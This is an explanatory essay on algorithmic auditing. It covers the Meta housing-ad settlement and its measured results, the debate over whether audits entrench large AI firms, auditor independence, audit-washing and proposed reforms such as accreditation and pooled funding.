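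In 2019 Facebook settled with the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, and agreed to change how advertisers could target housing adverts. Sapiezynski and colleagues later audited two Facebook tools that find people who resemble an advertiser's existing customers, including Special Ad Audience, which was meant for adverts in sensitive areas such as housing. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this audit found persistent demographic bias despite the settlement.

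The Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, in June 2022 and settled the same month. The complaint covered the targeting options, the tools for finding similar people, and the delivery software. According to the department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta agreed to stop using Special Ad Audience for housing adverts, build a system to reduce disparities in delivery, and pay a penalty of $115,054. The penalty was the maximum under the Fair Housing Act but trivial for Meta.

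### The agreed measure and the outside reviewer

Meta's new Variance Reduction System adjusts the company's bids in the auction that decides which advert a user sees. If an advert is reaching too few men, for instance, the system can raise the bid for users it predicts will correct the balance.

The settlement measures success by comparing two sets of shares. The eligible ratio is a group's share of all the adverts that the target audience saw on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The delivery ratio is the group's share of the times this particular advert appeared, which advertisers call impressions. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

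variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

If the eligible ratio is 55% women and 45% men, but 67% of the advert's impressions go to women and 33% to men, the variance is ½ × (12 + 12) = 12%. To match the eligible ratio, 12% of the impressions would have to move from women to men. Meta takes most users' sex from their profiles but estimates their race from surname and postcode.

The parties then agreed what share of housing adverts had to stay below a variance of 10%, and what share below 5%. The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) told the court that these targets would rise in three steps during 2023. The table covers adverts with more than 1,000 impressions, which are the vast majority of housing adverts.

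| Share of adverts with variance | Target, April 2023 | Result, January to April 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By sex, at most 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| By sex, at most 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| By estimated race, at most 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| By estimated race, at most 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

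Guidehouse, a consultancy that Meta proposed and paid and the Justice Department approved, reported these results in its first and fifth reviews, both titled *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023 and 2024). Meta met every target in both periods. The system was already running when the first period began on 10 January 2023, so the figures show that it improved but not how skewed the adverts were before it existed.

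The reviewer, Guidehouse, carried out only a limited verification. It recalculated the variance from totals that Meta supplied for each advert. Its results matched Meta's exactly, which rules out arithmetic errors, but this check couldn't detect wrong totals. Guidehouse also created artificial users and adverts to test Meta's calculations. In the first review, the random noise that Meta adds to protect privacy cut the share of artificial adverts under the 5% threshold from 54% to 33%. The noise therefore probably made Meta's results look worse, although the fifth review found circumstances in which it could make them look better.

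### An independent test of Meta's system

Imana and colleagues tested the system without Meta's help. They ran 36 pairs of identical adverts for 24 hours, at $20 each, and labelled only one advert in each pair as housing, which switched the system on for that advert. The adverts were for things like golf, hair products and universities rather than housing, because Meta can reject a housing advert that lacks the label. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records, which list race and sex.

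The variance by race was above 10% without the system in all 18 pairs that measured it. With the system, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance by sex was below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs even without the system, so there was less to correct.

The test has one weakness that favours Meta. Outsiders can't see the eligible ratio, so the researchers estimated it by averaging the results of the adverts that ran with the system on, which almost guarantees that those adverts look close to the target. The system did show adverts for golf and for hair products to audiences with a similar racial mix, but the test can't confirm that this was the mix the settlement required.

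Delivery was fairer with Meta's system on, but adverts reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12% more. In four of six comparisons for the hair-product advert, the gap narrowed while both groups saw less of the advert. Imana and colleagues found that dividing an advert's budget between groups reached more people in every group at lower cost than Meta's system did, which suggests that this loss was avoidable.

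They also found two gaps in the agreed measure. It counts impressions instead of people, so showing an advert once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. It also gives small adverts the same weight as large ones. The 10% target for race allows Meta to exempt 19% of adverts. Using data on political adverts, they calculated that exempting the largest 19% would leave 79% of impressions uncorrected. They did not find that Meta had done this, and the reviewer could check by comparing the sizes of the adverts that pass and fail.

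### What the court's backing added

Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts, so its effect there can be compared with its effect on housing adverts, where Meta's commitment was binding. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product advert as housing, about 43% to 44% of its impressions went to Black users. With a job or credit label, the figure was 55% to 60%, close to the 60% to 65% with no label. The variance under those labels stayed above 10%, the limit that most housing adverts had to meet. The comparison used one advert and three audiences and needs repeating, but it suggests that the legal targets mattered more than the technology.

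The settlement required Meta to meet numerical targets by set dates and file a report every four months, and it let a judge settle disputes over what information Meta had to provide. Uninvited auditors had shown the bias but could not impose any of these requirements. The parties do not seem to have needed the judge much, as the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, last updated in November 2025, contains no filings after January 2023.

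The agreement was due to end on 27 June 2026. Unless the parties extended it, Meta no longer has to meet the targets or pay for reviews, though the Fair Housing Act still applies. The Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reviews, none of which covers the agreement's final 22 months. Meta's advertising rules still treated housing as a special category in September 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to such pages, but the rules don't show whether the system still adjusts bids. An outsider could check by repeating the paired test, which cost about $1,440 in adverts for the 36 main pairs.

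Adverts for education were outside the settlement, and the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta over them in Washington, D.C., in February 2025. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *New Lawsuit Challenges Big Tech Firm Meta for Discrimination in Advertising* cites research which found that Black users were more likely to see adverts for for-profit colleges, and white users were more likely to see adverts for public ones. The court refused to dismiss the case in July 2025, according to the Washington Lawyers' Committee's *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising* (2025), but that ruling doesn't establish that Meta discriminated. Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, argues that state consumer protection law can fill some of the gap as the federal government pulls back from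 civil rights enforcement.

### Which conditions go with which outcome

After an audit finds bias, the measured gap may narrow, the company may withdraw the product, or a law or lawsuit may follow. One audit can lead to several of these outcomes, or to little change.

| Case | Publicity | Legal force | Repeat test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender classification by Microsoft, IBM and Face++ | Rivals named together in the press | None | After 15 months | Gap narrowed |
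| Facebook's tools for finding similar customers | Wide | Private settlement in 2019 | By outsiders | Bias persisted, and Meta gave up one tool for housing under the 2022 settlement |
| Facebook's housing adverts | Wide | Court judgment with targets | Every four months | Gap narrowed on the agreed measure |
| Facebook's job and credit adverts | Meta announced a voluntary extension | No binding targets | One small test by outsiders | Little change |
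| Facebook's college adverts | Published research | None at first | None before the lawsuit | Lawsuit, undecided in July 2025 |
| Face recognition for police | Audits, then mass protests in 2020 | Bans or limits in some cities and states | Several on related tasks | IBM left the market, and Amazon and Microsoft paused police sales |

Publicity was enough to narrow the gap in gender classification, where the fix was cheap and also made the product more accurate. Raji and Buolamwini think it helped that the audit named several competitors at once, because none wanted to be the last to improve. Birhane and colleagues similarly found that audits with consequences tend to name a specific target. But Megvii said less publicly in English than the other companies and improved as much as any of them. Embarrassment in the American press may therefore matter less than the private warning or the competition.

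Reducing the skew in housing adverts made them more expensive, which gives a company less reason to do it voluntarily. The improvement came with targets and regular measurement. Legal force alone was not enough, since the 2019 settlement left bias in place.

The withdrawals are the hardest outcome to attribute to an audit. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft restricted sales of facial recognition to the police in June 2020, more than two years after Gender Shades and during nationwide protests over racial justice. Campaigners had already cited the audit, so it may have contributed, but the timing suggests the protests were the immediate cause.

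These cases became well known partly because something changed after the audits, so they can't show how often audits fail. By contrast, most of the auditors questioned for the 2022 field scan had seen their recommendations ignored.

### Equal errors and harmful uses

A program can be equally accurate for every group and still do harm. If the police use face recognition to identify people at a protest, a program that works equally well on everyone lets them identify more people than one that often fails on some groups. Critics therefore object that an audit of error rates can improve a product that should not exist and give its maker a good result to advertise. *Saving Face* similarly argues that reducing disparities in gender classification may not be the most ethical aim for an audit.

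Fixing bias can also cause harm. After Gender Shades, IBM built a more varied collection of faces from photographs on Flickr. The photographs' owners had allowed others to reuse them, but the people pictured had not agreed to their use in training face recognition.

Defenders of such audits can reply that measuring a product doesn't mean endorsing it. Shareholders cited Gender Shades when they asked Amazon to stop selling face recognition to the police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to federal agencies. Unequal errors also matter wherever the software is already in use, because a false match can lead the police to the wrong person. Raji and Buolamwini accept that equal error rates don't make a system just or prevent its abuse.

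The objection is right that a small gap can't justify a use, but that is a reason to keep measuring the gap and also ask whether the use is justified. Microsoft had almost closed its gap in gender classification by August 2018, but two years later it said it would not sell face recognition to the police until the federal government had regulated the technology.

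## The argument over whether auditing strengthens large firms

In 2023 the AI Now Institute, an American research group that opposes the concentration of power in the technology industry, argued that audits could strengthen the companies they examine. Studies of other industries support part of this argument by showing that auditors tend to be lenient with clients who choose and pay them. There is much less evidence that AI audits have given large developers an advantage over smaller ones, or that legislators have adopted audits in place of stricter laws.

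### The AI Now Institute's case

The institute objected to treating bias as a flaw in the software that engineers can find and fix. A laboratory-like test leaves out how an employer or a police force will use the system, and who has power over whom. The institute cited Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald, who worry that a focus on fairness stops people from asking whether a system would be just even if it worked perfectly. Broader "socio-technical" audits consider the setting, but the institute thought their benchmarks were vague and that hardly anyone had put them into practice.

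The AI Now Institute also objected that if the law relies on outsiders to find harm, the work falls to researchers and affected communities, who have far less money than the companies. In the introduction to the same report, it wrote that policies built on third-party evaluation "play directly into the tech company playbook" because they place responsibility for finding harm outside the company.

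The institute worried most that audits might draw attention away from more fundamental measures and risk "entrenching power within the tech industry". Audits require inspections and paperwork but don't change a company's business model, so the company can absorb them as a cost of doing business. They also rarely address competition. The institute wanted companies to demonstrate that they comply with the law. It also wanted stricter merger control and outright bans on some uses, such as software that claims to read employees' emotions.

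As evidence, the institute cited the industry's enthusiasm. Microsoft, Google, IBM and others had launched their own auditing tools, and a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce told a House hearing in 2022 that prescriptive regulation was premature and that business supported voluntary frameworks. This shows that companies prefer voluntary schemes to binding rules, but not that they would welcome a compulsory audit by an auditor they did not choose.

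The institute still supported some kinds of audit. It called audits by outsiders, such as Gender Shades, pivotal for campaigners, and it wanted legal protection for researchers who scrape websites. It also approved of inspections in which a regulator asks a narrow legal question, as Australia's competition authority did about the algorithms of the travel site Trivago.

The institute's own alternative, which would put the legal burden of proof on developers, would still need somebody else to examine the proof. The institute cites finance as an industry where companies have to show that they follow the rules, but listed companies do this partly by paying for external audits.

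### What the institute has said since

The institute's later work focuses less on audits and more on economic power. When a group of senators published a roadmap for AI policy in 2024, the institute's directors, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, said the nine private forums that preceded it had "functioned as a stalling tactic" that diverted momentum into an industry-dominated process. In *Artificial Power*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) described a "misplaced focus" on whether a particular AI system is good or bad, and said people should ask instead whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society. The AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* addressed the economic interests of working people.

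But the AI Now Institute still called for testing in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, an article in Tech Policy Press. It wanted systems validated before release and throughout their use, alongside firm bans on the worst abuses. The article also criticised a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a federal law centred on transparency, which the institute feared would undermine stronger state laws. In November 2026 the latest items on the institute's front page concerned jobs, data centres and the new Congress, and no headline mentioned audits.

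The critics and the auditors overlap. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote Gender Shades, and Abeba Birhane, who led the survey of 341 audit papers, contributed to or commented on *Artificial Power*.

"Entrenchment" can mean that large firms gain an advantage over smaller competitors, or that they become harder for regulators and the public to control. Audits could cause one without the other. High audit costs could drive out small developers even if every audit were done well. A lenient auditor could protect companies of any size from regulators and the public.

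### Fixed costs and small developers

Some audit costs, such as learning how a model works and writing a report, don't depend on the client's size. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit of a frontier developer costs between $300,000 and $600,000. The table applies the midpoint of that range to companies with invented revenues.

| Developer's annual revenue | Cost of audit | Share of revenue |
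|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $450,000 | 9% |
| $500 million | $450,000 | 0.09% |
| $10 billion | $450,000 | 0.0045% |
| $10 billion, with 20 times as much to examine | $9 million | 0.09% |

If both paid the same price for an audit, the smallest company would spend a share of its revenue 2,000 times as large as the largest company's share. Even if the largest company's audit cost 20 times as much, the smallest company's share would be 100 times as large. Staff time and record-keeping would add to the cost. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which listed American companies spent an average of $2.2 million to comply with the financial reporting rules of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, though this is not the price of an AI audit.

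The arithmetic supports the institute, but most of the laws spare small firms. Illinois will require audits only from developers with revenue above $500 million, for whom a $450,000 audit would cost less than 0.09% of revenue. The EU's Digital Services Act requires external audits only of services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Because the threshold is based on users rather than revenue, the non-profit Wikipedia needs an audit, as Google does. The EU's AI Act lets most providers assess themselves and calls for lower assessment fees for small companies. New York City's hiring law does not exempt small employers, but they can reduce the cost by relying on an audit their software vendor has arranged.

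A small developer that the law exempts from auditing may still need an audit to win a contract. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI, with particularly strict rules for health and defence. They acknowledge that some start-ups might decide not to launch a product. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, also warns that high prices could shut out smaller firms (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). These are predictions, and neither Desai nor Brundage and colleagues cite a count of products that developers abandoned because of an audit.

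Exemptions could also leave dangerous models unaudited. A small company could use specialised data to train a model that is dangerous in one field, such as biology, but scores poorly on general tests. Brundage and colleagues suggest that regulators with technical knowledge could quickly exempt low-risk companies. But this would give regulators more discretion, and large firms can afford more lawyers to argue for an exemption.

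### Auditors who depend on a few rich clients

*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) examines how commercial interests shape audits under the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act. It describes three possible futures. In one, the Big Four accounting firms absorb the specialist start-ups and negotiate methods with their clients. In another, start-ups overtake the Big Four but depend on venture capital and on keeping clients happy. In the most hopeful, universities and non-profits develop the standard methods, and auditors are financially independent of the companies they audit.

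Terzis and colleagues thought the new laws had weak defences against commercial pressure. For example, an accounting firm may hire a specialist to examine a platform's algorithm. The specialist wants more work from the accounting firm, which wants more work from the platform. If the specialist finds something serious, the accounting firm can play it down in the final report.

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned in 2021, when the Digital Services Act was still a draft, that the platforms might capture their auditors. A law that makes only a few very large platforms buy audits leaves auditors with few customers, so losing one is expensive. In the first round, for instance, EY audited several services that belong to Google or Meta. Terzis and colleagues add that an auditor may also have ties to a platform's suppliers, such as companies that sell content moderation software.

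Some of these predictions can now be checked against the published audits. Terzis and colleagues expected the Big Four to do well, and three of them carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. They also asked whether PwC or EY would "think carefully" before publishing a negative report on Meta's or Google's recommender systems. In that first round, every service except Wikipedia received at least one negative conclusion, so the auditors were willing to criticise rich clients on some points. But EY passed Facebook on its alternative to the personalised feed without reporting whether a user's choice lasted. The reports can't show whether commercial pressure or the difficulty of the work explains such gaps.

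They also predicted that auditors would handle complex social questions by using a clause that lets them leave out anything they cannot audit, as long as they explain why. Auditors did leave many systemic-risk duties without a conclusion, though often because the European Commission was already investigating compliance with them.

The best evidence on payment comes from outside AI. Raji and colleagues describe a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common pool paid them instead of the factories they inspected. The trial, in the Indian state of Gujarat, also assigned auditors at random and rechecked some of their measurements, so it can't show how much the payment alone mattered. Other studies they cite point the same way:

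- Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to choose a lenient one.
- In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, auditors were more lenient towards companies they had inspected before.
- Financial auditors did worse work when the client seemed willing to buy other services from them later.

One study of a different kind of work, expert reports for companies facing a takeover, found no loss of quality from such extra services. But the effect appears in enough industries that AI auditors probably face it too. METR's investigators have admitted to a similar pressure, even though OpenAI did not pay them. How strong the effect is in AI is unknown.

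### Influence over the standards

A large company could also gain by helping to write the standards for everyone's audits. The accounting profession offers a precedent. According to Terzis and colleagues, founders of the firms that became Deloitte and PwC helped write an 1868 British law that required railways to use a form of accounting in which the founders specialised. Their firms then became major railway auditors. The profession has since supported many laws that require audits but has resisted laws on how to conduct them.

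Large platforms had less success when the Commission wrote its rules for audits under the Digital Services Act. The Commission wanted auditors to give "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence. Google warned that auditors would apply this standard inconsistently, and Booking.com argued that other industries generally reserve it for matters they can measure. The Commission kept the standard, as well as a requirement, opposed by Google and others, to publish the auditor's contract alongside the audit report. Accounting firms did better, because the final text gained a sentence stating that firms which audit a platform's accounts should remain eligible to carry out these audits, although this doesn't prove that the accounting firms asked for it.

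Platforms have the most influence later, when they propose the benchmarks for their own audits. Terzis and colleagues fear that platforms will choose auditors with easy benchmarks, and that what platforms and auditors agree on each year will gradually become the industry standard.

This would weaken the audits, but it wouldn't necessarily hurt smaller competitors, who might also welcome an easy standard. They would suffer if the standard required resources that only large companies have, such as a big compliance department. Vendors and large employers lobbied to narrow New York's hiring law, but the narrower law made it easier for companies of any size to avoid an audit. So there is evidence that the industry influences standards, but the claim that it uses them to keep out competitors is still a prediction.

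### Audit-washing and protection from lawsuits

In their paper for the German Marshall Fund, Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu use "audit-washing" to describe audits that give false assurance about a problematic or illegal practice. The company gets credit for being audited without doing the work that would justify that credit. Goodman and Tréhu say readers of an audit need to know who did it, what they examined, why and how.

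When the US Federal Trade Commission settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to obtain outside assessments of its privacy programme. In one of Goodman and Tréhu's examples, Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against it in several cases during the same period, including some that suggested it had broken federal wiretapping law. They explain that these assessments measure a company against its own goals, which they consider less rigorous than an audit against someone else's standard. By that definition, much of what Illinois will call an audit is an assessment, because it checks a developer against a framework the developer wrote.

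A company can also misuse a sound method. Raji and colleagues note that Clearview AI, which sells face recognition, claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups" according to a method used by the American Civil Liberties Union. The claim did not address the complaint that Clearview had collected people's photographs without permission.

The word "audit" is often misleading. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews publications about auditing AI as part of a larger system. More than half of them did not specify the auditor, and most of the people involved were neither external nor independent. Over 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals, so the findings apply more to research than to the services firms sell. Still, a customer told that a product passed an audit can't assume that an outsider examined it.

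These cases are good evidence that audit-washing happens, but it is less clear that an audit protects a company in court. Goodman and Tréhu mention laws that could make an audit a condition of immunity from lawsuits, but California removed such a provision before passing its law on verification organisations. The NTIA, an American government agency, has suggested that a healthy system may need to expose auditors to liability while protecting researchers from it. An auditor who could lose a lawsuit over a careless certificate would have a reason not to issue one, although the cost of insurance might discourage small audit firms.

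### Whether audits displace stronger rules

Testing whether audits displace other measures would require knowing what legislators would have done without audits. But the European Union shows that a government can require audits and adopt other measures too. Its AI Act requires assessments of high-risk systems and also bans employers from using AI to infer emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. This is close to the ban the AI Now Institute wanted. In 2022 the EU also adopted the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms that requires independent audits of how those companies profile consumers.

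Brennan and colleagues celebrate the US government's antitrust victories over Google, won during the same years as the debate about AI audits. But Congress has not passed a general audit requirement or the bans the institute wants. The White House Accord may have reduced the pressure for legislation, since it let six companies promise audits without facing penalties. This is unproven, because Congress had not passed such laws before the accord either.

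Supporters of auditing can also reply that stronger rules depend on facts that audits supply. A ban on emotion recognition does little if nobody can find out which employers use it. Regulators often can't investigate alone. Raji and colleagues point out that a 2022 bill would have given the Federal Trade Commission 75 new staff because the agency lacked the capacity to examine algorithms. They also credit outsiders' audits with contributing to lawsuits, congressional hearings and the withdrawal of products. The institute itself cites several of these audits. Its objection is therefore strongest against laws that require only an audit, and much weaker where an audit helps a regulator enforce a limit.

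### The case for protected outsiders

Raji and colleagues agree with many of the institute's criticisms but draw a different conclusion. They say an audit may be no different from a company auditing itself if the company chooses the auditor, pays the fee, sets the scope and faces few consequences. They want to change those conditions, and they compared audits in fields such as finance, food safety and health care to work out how.

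The proposed system would start by collecting reports of harm caused by AI in a national database, and auditors would concentrate on the systems that attract many complaints. In nursing homes, complaints have predicted the results of later inspections. But people in poor neighbourhoods complain less about some problems, so the database's operators would have to seek out reports from groups that seldom file them.

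An auditor could then ask, for example, whether an advertising platform violates a specific provision of the Fair Housing Act, rather than looking for "bias" in general. This responds to the institute's complaint that nobody knows what AI audits are for, but it would not help with harms that no law yet covers.

An oversight board would approve auditors and arrange access to data. All the audit systems in the comparison gave auditors some confidential information, so Raji and colleagues don't accept trade secrets as a reason to refuse access. Access could be indirect, as when a government laboratory tests a face recognition program without receiving its code. In an interview with Stanford HAI, Raji suggested that the Federal Trade Commission could share its existing access with qualified auditors. Academics, campaign groups, law firms and journalists could all qualify.

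Finally, at least a summary of every audit would go into a register, so a company could not use a confidentiality agreement to hide a bad result.

This design would reduce the burden on outsiders by giving them legal protection, data and possibly public money. It would not force a company to stop selling a harmful product. It doesn't exist yet, so its benefits are also predictions, though evidence from other industries supports them.

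### Financial auditing after Enron

Financial auditing is the best test of whether reform can fix a compromised profession. The energy company Enron overstated its profits by $1.5 billion while paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, for both auditing and consulting. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

Research that Raji and colleagues cite suggests that the board improved auditing. Auditors it could inspect did better work than those it could not, most of whom audited foreign companies. Its inspections also drove some weaker auditors out of the market. To encourage improvement, the board keeps certain criticisms private if the audit firm fixes the problem within 12 months. Farley and Lansang draw on this history to argue that governments should require professional audits of AI.

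But Brundage and colleagues describe how financial auditors still gave clients rubber-stamp approval before the 2008 crisis, which came six years after Congress created the board. The reform also left the largest firms dominant. Terzis and colleagues report that the Big Four served 497 of the 500 companies in the S&P 500 index in 2017. Oversight can therefore make audits more reliable and still leave a few firms in control of the auditing business, which is part of what the AI Now Institute fears.

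### Proposed reforms

Five reforms come up repeatedly in this debate. Each addresses only some of the ways in which audits might favour large firms.

| Reform | How it works | Problem it addresses | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | A recognised body checks auditors' skills and can withdraw its approval | Audit-washing by unqualified auditors | Entry costs may favour large audit firms |
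| An auditor of auditors | A board sets standards, inspects audits and punishes bad work | Lenient auditors and standards that clients control | Industry or government may capture the board |
| Pooled funding | Companies pay into a fund, which pays the auditors | Dependence on clients, and possibly costs for small developers | The fund may depend on a few large companies |
| Assigned auditors | A neutral body chooses the auditor for each company | Shopping for a lenient auditor | The company may still restrict access |
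| Conflict disclosure | Auditors reveal their commercial ties to the company | Hidden dependence on the client | The ties remain |

Raji and colleagues find strong support for training and accreditation, but mixed evidence that government licences improve quality. Licences also tend to reduce the number of people who can do the work, and auditors are already scarce. The NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* calls for more investment in training.

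Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke auditors' credentials. The non-profit could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access to see whether the results agree. It would have several sources of funding, and it would seek legitimacy in more than one country so that no single government could easily control it.

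They don't recommend a particular way of paying auditors, because there is little evidence about which would suit AI, but they see promise in payment by regulators or insurers. An insurer that covers a developer's losses wants to know the real risk, but it has less reason to care about harm that never leads to a claim, such as bias that job applicants can't detect.

Pooled funding could also make audits affordable for small companies. If each developer paid 0.05% of its revenue, a company with $10 billion in revenue would contribute $5 million, and one with $5 million would contribute $2,500 instead of paying $450,000 for its own audit. The 0.05% rate is hypothetical. Large developers would presumably object to paying for their competitors' audits.

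The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) combines several of these ideas in a proposed federal clearinghouse, which would accredit auditors, collect fees from industry and assign an auditor to each company. Companies would no longer choose or directly pay their auditors. But the fee would be "opt-in", and a developer that expects a bad result has the most reason to stay out unless the law or its customers require it to join.

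Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent reviews of audit quality. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so rules that favour accredited firms could bring it business. Other supporters also have interests. Brundage's co-authors include people at audit organisations and an AI insurer, and Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* promotes a market for AI assurance. Developers can benefit from the good publicity an audit brings, particularly if they control the audit's terms. The AI Now Institute doesn't sell audits, but it competes with supporters of auditing for legislators' attention.

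None of the five reforms would stop legislators from treating an audit requirement as a substitute for a ban or a competition case. Legislators could avoid this by specifying in the same law what happens to a product that fails its audit.
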